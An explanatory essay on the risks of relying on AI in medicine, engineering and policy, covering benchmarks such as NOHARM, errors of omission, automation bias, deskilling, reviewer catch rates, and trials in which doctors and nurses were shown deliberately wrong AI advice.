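# The risks of relying on AI in medicine, civil engineering and public policy

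## Very good answers and right answers

Doctors, structural engineers and civil servants increasingly work with AI. Some systems do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan. Others are language models, which are trained on text and write answers, documents or computer code on request. A language model can suggest a treatment, set up the design of a steel frame or draft a regulation, and a professional usually reviews the result before anyone acts on it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians already use language models. Mistakes in these fields can injure people who had no part in making them, often irreversibly.

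AI systems do very well on the usual measures. Language models have run out of room to improve on the traditional tests of medical knowledge, as Wu and colleagues note, and have outscored humans on diagnosis and treatment planning. These measures are nearly always averages, calculated as the share of test cases in which the system gave an acceptable answer. But a patient needs the right answer about her own case, and a system that is right 98 times in 100 may still be wrong about hers. The same is true for a particular bridge or safety rule.

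Average scores are still useful. A hospital choosing between two tools should prefer the one with the higher score if it knows nothing about its next patient. The risk arises when people treat the score as assurance that a particular answer is right, or when the few failures behind a high score are the dangerous ones.

### What an average leaves out

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the plasma cells, a type of white blood cell. One of the main criteria for diagnosing it is the share of plasma cells in a bone marrow sample spread on a glass slide. The World Health Organization's 2022 criteria set the threshold at 10%. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) examines programs that sort marrow cells automatically and points out that plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells on a slide. A program can therefore get a "deceptively high" score by sorting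 the other cells correctly.

In a hypothetical slide of 1,000 cells, 100 are plasma cells, which puts the patient exactly at the threshold. A program labels all 900 other cells correctly and recognises 50 of the plasma cells. Its accuracy is therefore 95%, but it reports a plasma cell share of 5%, half of what the diagnosis requires. A doctor who relies on that figure may send a patient with cancer home.

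A better measure for this is sensitivity, the share of actual plasma cells that the program finds, which is 50% here. But sensitivity is also an average. Gitau describes a program that does well on typical plasma cells but fails on the plasmablastic variety, which is most common in aggressive disease, where correct sorting matters most for treatment. Only a breakdown by cell type would reveal this failure. Such programs also tend to discard information about individual cases. If a program assigns a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and 48% of being something else, it usually reports only "plasma cell", so the pathologist doesn't learn how uncertain the classification was.

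Researchers score a program by comparing its output with labels that experts gave the same cells, but experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells often enough to change some diagnoses. If one expert supplies the labels, the program learns that expert's habits, while a majority vote removes the record of any disagreement. An accuracy of 94% therefore means 94% agreement with a particular group of people. Gitau argues that when two haematologists differ over a cell, neither is simply wrong. That seems fair for borderline cells, but it doesn't excuse a program that misses cells every haematologist would recognise. Gitau's essay explains how a high score can conceal a dangerous failure, but it contains no original measurements and leaves open how often this happens.

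A score can also hide an entire type of error. An AI can make an error of commission, by including something wrong such as an inappropriate drug, or an error of omission, by leaving out something necessary such as a test the patient needed. *IatroBench* (2026) scored the two separately on clinical questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm by commission, which is close to zero, and 1.13 for harm by omission. A test that measured only commission would have ranked it among the safest models. Omissions are also harder for reviewers to find. Williams (2026) observes in *From Process to Evidence* that someone reviewing a legal draft can check a false citation against the record, but has to do the work again to find what is missing, because nothing in the document points to it.

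A system that has succeeded at a task once may fail at it the next time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser, and ran each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only slightly. However, the tasks were web research and customer service, which differ from hospital work, and the newest models broke safety constraints much less often than older ones.

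Rabanser and colleagues also kept safety out of the overall average score, a choice other fields could copy. They reasoned that a system could behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and an average would obscure the difference. Aviation regulators think similarly. The US target for aircraft is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a test of a few hundred questions could not come close to confirming that a system meets such a target.

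### Whether anyone can test the answer

The average quality of a model's answers matters less when someone can test each answer before using it. A proof checker, for example, is a program that verifies every logical step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and it rejects a bad proof however persuasive it looks. If a model writes ten bad proofs for each good one, the checker discards the ten and little harm follows. Much of structural engineering comes close to this, because an engineer can check the forces in a beam with a second calculation. But the proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, and the second calculation confirms only the forces under the stated loads. If those loads are wrong, the two calculations can match and the beam can still fail.

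In much of medicine, it may take weeks or years to find out whether a treatment was right. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence, because some patients recover despite bad advice and others die despite good advice. Researchers can learn from thousands of outcomes which advice works better on average, but a doctor who has to decide this afternoon cannot test in time whether the advice is right for this patient.

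In public policy, people partly disagree about what a right answer would be. A draft regulation contains statements that anyone can check, such as whether a cited study exists, along with forecasts that only time can test and judgements about whose interests should count for more. Naito (2026) explains in *Flow-by-Flow* that this mixture makes extra work for reviewers, who must decide what sort of statement a passage is before judging it, because a fact has to be true, an inference plausible and an opinion justified. A language model may mix all three in one paragraph, in the same tone, so a reviewer can mistake a factual error for a debatable opinion.

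These situations often occur in the same document. A treatment plan may include both a dose calculation that a pharmacist can verify in a minute and a choice of drug that nobody can verify for a year.

The distinction matters more because AI has advanced further in fields where answers can be tested quickly, such as mathematics and programming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, records that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and stronger models have followed since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with easily verified results and performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials of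 open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that the most advanced agents produced.

One round of rejected papers can show that a gap exists, but it will take the planned repeat trials to show whether it is growing. Research papers also differ from treatment plans. Even so, the gap is a concern for anyone relying on AI, because the most impressive results come from work in which a machine can catch the errors, and those results may raise people's confidence in work where only a human reviewer can catch an error before it harms someone.

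### Automation bias and deskilling

A reviewer who accepts a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves is showing automation bias, which aviation researchers were studying decades before language models existed. Bengio and colleagues describe it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them, and they trace the evidence back to aviation and other monitoring work.

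*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each worked at a simplified cockpit display, keeping a symbol on a moving target and responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

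Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it. But of the six events that the aid failed to announce, they missed 2.44 on average, while the unaided students missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so people can apparently fail to check a system even when they know it makes mistakes.

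(In this older literature, omission and commission errors belong to the human, who overlooks what the machine failed to flag or obeys a wrong prompt. Medical and legal writers now use the words for faults in the AI's output. The reviewer's own failure to notice is better called a missed error, to keep the two apart.)

Expertise may protect people from automation bias less than one might hope. In the opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein argues that the bias is somewhat bounded among experts, because they keep the skills needed to notice a mistake, and worse among lay users, who never had them. The claim about lay users is plausible, but a 2010 research review gives reason to doubt the claim about experts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in novices and experts alike, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that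 simple practice does not cure it. Staff on a hospital ward on a busy night work under similar conditions.

Bengio and colleagues cite newer evidence for this from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held a favourable view of AI. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the screen design and how accountable people are for the result, so no single figure will apply across workplaces. Researchers have to measure it separately in doctors and nurses, through experiments that give them wrong AI advice.

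Deskilling, a slower process, is the loss of a professional's unaided ability after a period of working with AI. Aviation again provides an earlier example. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, reported that pilot trainers had noticed "perceptible skill losses" in pilots who used automatic equipment extensively. One airline doubled part of its training time for first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated aircraft before moving to an older type. No accident investigation had yet cited the loss of skill as a cause, and many crews regularly switched off the autopilot to keep in practice. Wiener and Curry also credited automation with large gains in safety. Collisions with terrain fell dramatically after Congress required a device that warns pilots of approaching ground.

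Later work suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, describes a study of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-eye skills, such as scanning instruments and steering, had held up reasonably well. They did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged when to abandon a landing approach, and only one finished the exercise without an error. The group was small and nobody had tested the same pilots before they came to depend on automation, so the study can't show how much skill each had lost. But the pilots did worse at the mental skills, keeping track of a situation and working out where they were, which are closer to what a doctor or engineer needs when checking an AI's answer.

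People may also fail to notice that they have lost skill. The Flight Safety Foundation has described pilots who believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew every test manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline transport certificate. Research on deskilling from AI is still new. The best-known result is that doctors' rate of detecting tumours without AI fell by about 6 percentage points after some months of using it. Bengio and colleagues, who cite this result, caution that a short-term adjustment is hard to tell from a lasting change.

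### Counting the errors that get through

The quality of the AI and the attention of the reviewer combine in a short formula:

**errors that get through = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds before anyone uses the output. Naito writes the expected number of missed errors as Vp(1 − d), where V is the number of cases, p is the probability of error and d is the catch rate. The figures below are illustrative and apply this formula to 10,000 cases.

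| Error rate | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% | 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 |

Halving the error rate halves the harm if reviewers stay as alert as before. But if their catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, 50 errors get through with the better system, compared with 40 with the worse one. The break-even catch rate is 60%. Nobody has shown that reviewers slip from 80% to exactly 50%, but Naito cites research in which they check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. The bottom row is also plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. Planting errors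 is the usual way to measure a catch rate.

An institution in this position may believe that things are improving, because it normally hears only about the errors its reviewers catch, and those fall from 160 to 50 between the first and third rows of the table.

Checking less can even be the sensible response to a better system. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a set of financial figures to check, where checking every line took 27 minutes in total and an escaped error counted as a loss of ten hours. Full checking then saves time on average only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer did check more as the stated error rate rose, though not in the pattern that the paper's theory predicted, and the result is not direct evidence about people. The same arithmetic applies to anyone, though, and the threshold falls as errors become more harmful. If an escaped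 error meant a loss of a hundred hours, full checking would be worthwhile above 0.45%. For a wrong dose or an undersized column the threshold would be lower still, so light checking that makes sense for routine paperwork can be reckless in a hospital.

People could still do worse without the AI. If professionals working alone made mistakes in 3% of cases, they would make 300 in 10,000, and every row of the table would be a large improvement. A fair comparison also has to count the right answers that a reviewer changes into wrong ones, which the formula omits. Naito replies that the absolute number of failures matters in dangerous fields, and that output that is easy to produce tends to multiply the cases. With 30,000 cases, a 1% error rate and a 50% catch rate, 150 errors get through. This reply is stronger where AI creates new documents to review than in a clinic, where, as Naito accepts,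 the number of patients sets the volume.

Williams lists three things that anyone relying on a tool needs to know: how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to notice in time. A single catch rate blends the last two, so the calculation has to be done separately for each grade of harm. Suppose that 190 of the 200 errors in the first row are slips of wording and 10 are dangerous doses. A reviewer who finds 155 of the slips and 5 of the doses has caught 160 errors, or 80%, but missed half of the dangerous ones.

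The formula also gives only an expected total, which can arise in very different ways. A hundred errors scattered at random over 10,000 cases give a reviewer a hundred separate chances to notice something. But if the same error occurs a hundred times, such as the same wrong interaction between two drugs in every patient who takes both, a reviewer will catch every copy or none, depending on whether they know the interaction. The average catch rate could be 50% in either situation. One advantage of repetition is that a single discovery can lead to the correction of every copy. Until then the copies accumulate, as when a wrong load assumption in a design template goes into each building that an office designs from it.

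## Medical advice from AI and the harm of what it leaves out

Applying that arithmetic to medical advice requires an error rate graded by how badly each error could hurt a patient. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) to measure this rate. NOHARM is a benchmark, a standard set of test cases with a scoring scheme, and its cases are based on questions that doctors asked specialists. The first version appeared in December 2025. A revised version followed in July 2026 and includes a randomised study of 101 doctors.

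### How NOHARM scores a treatment plan

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the records. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 and picked 149 that had enough detail and clinical importance. Specialists then approved ten in each of ten fields, such as cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases. The team changed details to hide the patients' identities and added information where a case had too little to judge. The cases are still messier than typical exam questions because they keep some of the gaps and distractions of the original consultations.

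For each case, the researchers needed a list of good and bad actions a doctor might take. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, such as ordering a urine culture or starting a five-day course of an antibiotic. After the team merged duplicates, 4,249 remained, or about 42 per case. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, producing 12,747 ratings.

The ratings run from 1 to 9 and express how far an action's expected benefit to the patient outweighs its expected harm. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below counts as an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the balance is uncertain. An error is mild if the action is rated 3 or 7, moderate if it is rated 2 or 8, and severe if it is rated 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way, so the figures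 for severe harm exclude errors whose severity the physicians disagreed on.

A system's overall score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. Precision is the share of the system's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. The researchers weight both by severity, counting a moderate item 8 times as heavily as a mild one and a severe item 24 times as heavily.

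Suppose a case has one action whose omission would cause severe harm, two whose omission would cause moderate harm and four whose omission would cause mild harm. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A plan that omits only the severe item includes six of the seven actions, or 86%. But its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%, and its F1 is only 62.5% even if it recommends nothing inappropriate.

Reading thousands of plans by hand would take too long, so language models match each plan to the list of actions. On a sample of 1,410 labels, their agreement with physicians was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among the physicians was 0.78. Eight language models also proposed the actions on the list. If all eight overlooked an important step, it may be missing from the list, and no system would lose marks for leaving it out.

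### How often the plans could cause severe harm

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical systems, which search medical articles and guidelines before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm. The clinical systems had the lowest rates, with no statistically significant differences among them. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that, among general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at almost one in four. Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, so the highest rate comes from an old model.

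More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and the share was higher in weaker systems. Nearly all the models did worse on recall than on precision, meaning that most of what they recommended was sound, but they didn't recommend enough.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary doctor who did nothing in any case. Doing nothing carried the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI systems, which is a serious argument for using them where the alternative is a long wait for a specialist. The 37% figure also makes the models look a little worse, because in the other 63% of cases there was no single step whose omission all three raters considered severe. GPT-5.5 therefore had the chance to make a severe omission in only 37% of cases, and it may have done so in up to 24% of those (8.9 divided by 37).

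Klaus and MacCarthy go too far in taking the results to mean that the best model's answers to health questions could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. A doctor had found these questions hard enough to send to a specialist, and most questions from the public are easier. Wu and colleagues describe the rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, not as rates of injury in practice. Harm would also require someone to follow the plan as if it were complete.

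Strict marking partly explains the number of omissions. The automatic grader often recorded an omission when a plan implied a step without stating it, and many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. General-purpose models also improved when the researchers asked for a complete plan, so some omissions came from how the question was worded. However, the ranking of the systems barely changed when the researchers removed counselling or any other category from the scoring, and strict marking does not easily explain the unanimous severe ratings.

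A further test used ten altered versions of each case, with changes that specialists had judged irrelevant to the right answer, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered versions. A doctor who has seen a system handle one patient well therefore has only limited reason to expect it to do the same for a similar patient whose notes are worded differently.

### Exam scores and the leaderboard

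Darwin, a model from OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI tool for doctors, scored 100% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that no system had done this before. But exam scores do not predict safety well. In the first version of NOHARM, models' safety correlated with their scores on existing benchmarks of general ability and medical knowledge at r = 0.61 to 0.64, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

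Squaring those numbers gives 0.37 to 0.41, so the older benchmarks accounted for roughly 40% of the variation in safety between models. Exam scores are therefore useful, but a buyer who relies on them will sometimes choose the less safe of two systems. They also become less useful as more systems score near 100%, because an exam cannot distinguish between systems that all get perfect scores.

NOHARM has a public ranking, ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*. ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard research network behind the benchmark, runs automated tests on systems that companies submit and reviews the results by hand before publishing them. Companies have been quick to advertise their positions on the leaderboard. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's LiSA system ranked first in July, with an F1 of 86.15% and potential for severe harm in 2.9%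 of cases. According to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, Medscape was reporting 88.6% for its Clarus model by late November, against 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0% for the best published competitors. Phull (2026), in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, writes that his company's tool also beat newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

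These are sellers' announcements, and a lead of two points shouldn't decide a purchase. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the rates of severe harm among the four clinical systems, even though one of them came first. An F1 of 88.6% also doesn't show how many cases involved a severe error.

ARISE has released only 30% of the cases and keeps the rest private, which gives some protection against companies training their systems specifically to do well on the test. When the researchers deliberately trained a model on the public cases, it became nearly perfect on those but did clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed that pattern.

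### Why a missing step escapes notice

One NOHARM case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. Five days after a dose of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, she had a severe reaction, with blue skin, unstable blood pressure and heart rate, a rash and violent shivering. She recovered and wanted to continue treatment. Her next dose was two weeks away, and her doctor asked whether she could continue.

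Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead cautiously, with protective drugs beforehand, a slower infusion and frequent checks. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, contacting her oncologist, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and desensitising her, if at all, only where intensive care was available.

A reader has a fair chance of catching the dangerous advice in Gemini's plan because it is written down. A doctor who feels uneasy about another infusion can look up the guidance on severe reactions, which is to stop the drug. The plan also left out the referral to an allergy specialist, which is harder to notice because nothing in the text prompts the doctor to check for it.

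Suppose GPT-5.5 had given its better plan without the referral. Every remaining step would be correct and would pass any check the doctor made. As Wu and colleagues put it, "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". To notice the omission, she would have to recall what else such a patient needs, not just recognize a false statement, and if she could do that reliably she might not have asked for advice. Checking can even make matters worse, because each correct step she confirms gives her another reason to trust the whole plan.

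The doctor therefore needs another way to find what the answer left out, such as a checklist or a second opinion. Wu and colleagues tried getting the second opinion from another AI, by having one model revise another's plan or merge several plans. This often helped, and reviewing a different model's work outperformed self-review by an average of 2.6 percentage points, presumably because different models omit different things. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and a weak final reviewer could make a good plan worse.

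### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Doctors using a good AI tool often do worse than the tool alone, even though they could always copy its answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was small and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone has persisted with much stronger models.

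The NOHARM study gave each of its 101 doctors six cases and asked for a written plan for each. The doctors worked in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice, so they might themselves have sent questions like these to a specialist. For two cases they could use the internet and reference works but no AI tools. For another two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for the other two they could use anything they liked. The researchers varied the order and scored all 606 plans the same way as the AI systems' plans.

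Doctors scored higher when they had access to AI. The gap between doctors who used it and those who did not was larger, but this comparison is weaker evidence because doctors who choose to consult an AI may differ in skill from those who don't, and may consult it on different cases. The assisted doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone.

Transcripts of the conversations suggest why. Doctors who used the AI sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. GPT-5.4 often raised an appropriate step that the doctor then left out of the written plan. Doctors also thought of appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's.

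A hypothetical case shows how these findings fit together. A patient needs ten steps. The doctor thinks of six, and the AI lists nine, including five of the doctor's. If the doctor adds two of the AI's other four steps, her plan has eight, which is better than her original six but worse than the AI's nine. If she adds all four, she has all ten.

AMBOSS, which sells such a tool, concludes that doctors too often ignore valuable recommendations and that patients are safer when doctors use AI. Commercial interest aside, there is a good argument for this. The assisted doctors had correct advice on their screens but left some of it out, and in a clinic each omitted step could have mattered to a patient. Specialists are scarce in many places, so without AI a doctor may have to wait weeks for a second opinion. On this view, doctors should defer to AI more than they do and should have a reason when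 they overrule it.

The opposing view is that a benchmark of written cases cannot settle how much doctors should defer to AI. In each case, someone had already examined the patient, decided what was relevant and written it down, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Most cases were puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or routine appointments. Physicians at academic centres supplied most of the ratings, and other good doctors might practise differently. Stanford Medicine (2026), introducing a report by ARISE itself, warns that many claims of "superhuman" performance come from narrow or controlled tests that lack the uncertainty and incomplete information of everyday care.

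The scoring also somewhat favours long plans. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored cost, so many wasteful tests fall into the uncertain band, where they have little effect on the score. A doctor who leaves out a marginal blood test may be using good judgement and still get no credit for it. Some of the doctors may also not have thought to write down routine advice that they would have given a real patient.

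These objections weaken the case for letting the AI decide, but they apply much less to a more modest change, in which doctors review an AI's suggestions one at a time and reject one only if they have a reason. The combined plans scored best because they kept the steps the doctors had contributed. Replacing the doctor's plan with the AI's would have removed those steps.

Even this modest change carries a risk that the study was not designed to measure. Adding every suggestion worked well because GPT-5.4's suggestions were mostly good, but doctors in the habit of accepting them would also accept the bad ones. Measuring that risk takes trials in which researchers deliberately give doctors wrong advice.

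## Doctors and nurses shown wrong AI advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues at several Pakistani hospitals ran a trial of this kind, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For each case, the doctors could open a recommendation from GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, or ignore it and rely on ordinary reference works.

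Half the doctors received GPT-4o's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says a trained doctor should be able to identify them. It also calls them hallucinations, the usual word for false statements that a model makes up. The trial therefore probably tested errors of commission and provides little evidence about the omissions that dominated in NOHARM.

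Doctors who saw only sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing the findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors who saw only sound advice scored 90.5%, and the others scored 76.1%.

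These averages understate the effect of a single piece of wrong advice, because both groups saw the same recommendations for three of the six cases. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given. Suppose doctors working unaided would have scored 75% on the three altered cases, and that right advice raised this to 85% while wrong advice lowered it to 57%. Harm would then account for 18 of the 28 points and missing help for the other 10. But if unaided doctors would have scored 57% anyway, the wrong advice did them no harm. The researchers conclude that the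 wrong advice worsened the doctors' performance by inducing automation bias, which is plausible, but this design can't establish it.

The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, though the training clearly didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. The sample was small, with 44 doctors instead of the planned 50, but the gap was well above the 8 points the trial was designed to detect, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the results depend on only three altered cases, and other errors might have been easier or harder to spot.

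GPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here because the researchers were testing the people reading the advice rather than the AI. A newer model would presumably make such errors less often, though doctors would still have to notice the ones it made.

### A traffic light beside the advice

The same team then tried to help doctors notice the errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. This time every doctor had access to the same flawed advice, but half also saw a warning display with a reminder of ChatGPT's average accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light.

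The rating was the average of the confidence scores that three language models gave the recommendation. According to the registered plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also generated the advice, so the rating was not a fully independent check. A red light meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was at or above that level but under 100%, and green meant all three models gave a score of 100%.

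Doctors with the display scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The 7.6 points can't be compared directly with the 14 points of damage in the first trial, because the scoring had changed. In the trial record that Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a correct next step earned one, whereas the plan for the first trial gave two points for each.

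A warning display can be wrong, by reassuring a doctor about a bad recommendation or raising doubts about a good one. The 7.6 points are an average over all the cases and colours, so they don't show how doctors fared when the display was wrong. The researchers had planned to compare the display's effect across colours, and that comparison matters more for safety than the average.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Under the colour rules, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% average 88% and produce a red light, while ratings of 99%, 98% and 97% produce an orange one. A wrong recommendation would rarely get a green light, because a slightly lower rating from one model is enough to prevent it. But many wrong recommendations could get an orange light, and so could many right ones, so an orange light would do little to help the doctor tell them apart. If all three models make the same mistake, the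 display gives her an extra reason to accept it.

False alarms may be the larger problem outside a trial. Suppose the display adds 20 points on cases where the advice is wrong but takes away 5 where it is right, because some doctors abandon good advice. If half the advice is wrong, the average gain is 7.5 points, close to what the trial found. If only 5% is wrong, the display lowers the average by 3.75 points. Nobody has shown that the display has this harmful effect, but a benefit measured when half the advice is wrong may not carry over to a clinic where nearly all of it is right.

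### Nurses and a misleading prediction

Hospitals also use AI to predict which patients are about to deteriorate. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested how such predictions affected the judgments of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed the vital signs and laboratory results from ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

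The participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both the percentage and the annotations. The engineers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

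The engineers measured the change in concern against how well the participants had told emergencies from other cases without AI, so performance could fall by more than 100%. Suppose participants without AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. On the most natural reading of the measure, a prediction that lowers their concern for an emergency patient by 3 points makes them 100% worse, because they now rate her as they would normally rate a patient in no danger. At 120% worse, the rating falls by 3.6 points to 3.4. A nurse who visits patients in order of concern would then reach the emergency patient after the stable ones.

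The figure measures ratings rather than actions, and a nurse whose concern drops from 9 to 6 may still go to the bedside. It also doesn't mean the participants made twice as many mistakes.

The annotations pointed to the data a nurse would need to judge the prediction, but they made no significant difference when they appeared beside it. Shown alone, they moved the ratings in the same directions as the predictions, but less strongly. The prediction was a solid red bar, and Rayo says in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the bar overwhelmed any effect the annotations had. Nurses can see a bar's conclusion at a glance, whereas they still have to interpret highlighted data. Participants followed wrong predictions even when the annotations beside them didn't support the conclusion. Skitka's students had similarly followed a wrong instruction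 even though a gauge in front of them showed the correct reading.

The study also weakens a common argument for combining people with AI, that each will cover for the other's weaknesses. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy without AI, but when they saw its predictions for those cases, they abandoned their own good judgement instead of correcting it. Morey, Rayo and Woods think the participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that laziness was not the cause. The first claim fits the ratings well, but the second is harder to establish, because a participant who wasn't trying could give the same rating as one who tried and was misled.

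The study had 462 participants, many more than the 20 to 30 in the team's usual projects. But about 97% were students, mostly undergraduates, who took part through a course activity. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how an experienced intensive-care team would respond.

### Testing people and AI together

The Ohio State team has been developing its approach, called Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. A hospital using it would first assemble difficult cases, including some that the AI handles well, some where its performance is middling and some where it is badly wrong. The tool's intended users on the staff would then judge the cases with and without it. The hospital would report the results separately for each level of AI performance, not as a single average.

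The nursing results show how an average can hide serious harm. Suppose a predictor is highly accurate for 90 patients out of 100 and badly misleading for the other 10. If nurses perform about 60% better with the accurate predictions and about 110% worse with the misleading ones, the average effect is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110, an improvement of 43%. A hospital that saw only this average would buy the tool, and might be right to. But it wouldn't know that for 10 patients in every 100, the tool leaves its nurses unable to recognise an emergency.

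The same figures also support using the tool, because the average effect stays positive until misleading predictions exceed about 35% of the total. A real tool would also produce many middling predictions, which have smaller effects in either direction, and missing one emergency may do more harm than recognising another does good. Still, a tool that sometimes misleads nurses badly could prevent more harm than it causes. If the hospital goes ahead, it can use the separate results to see what to guard against.

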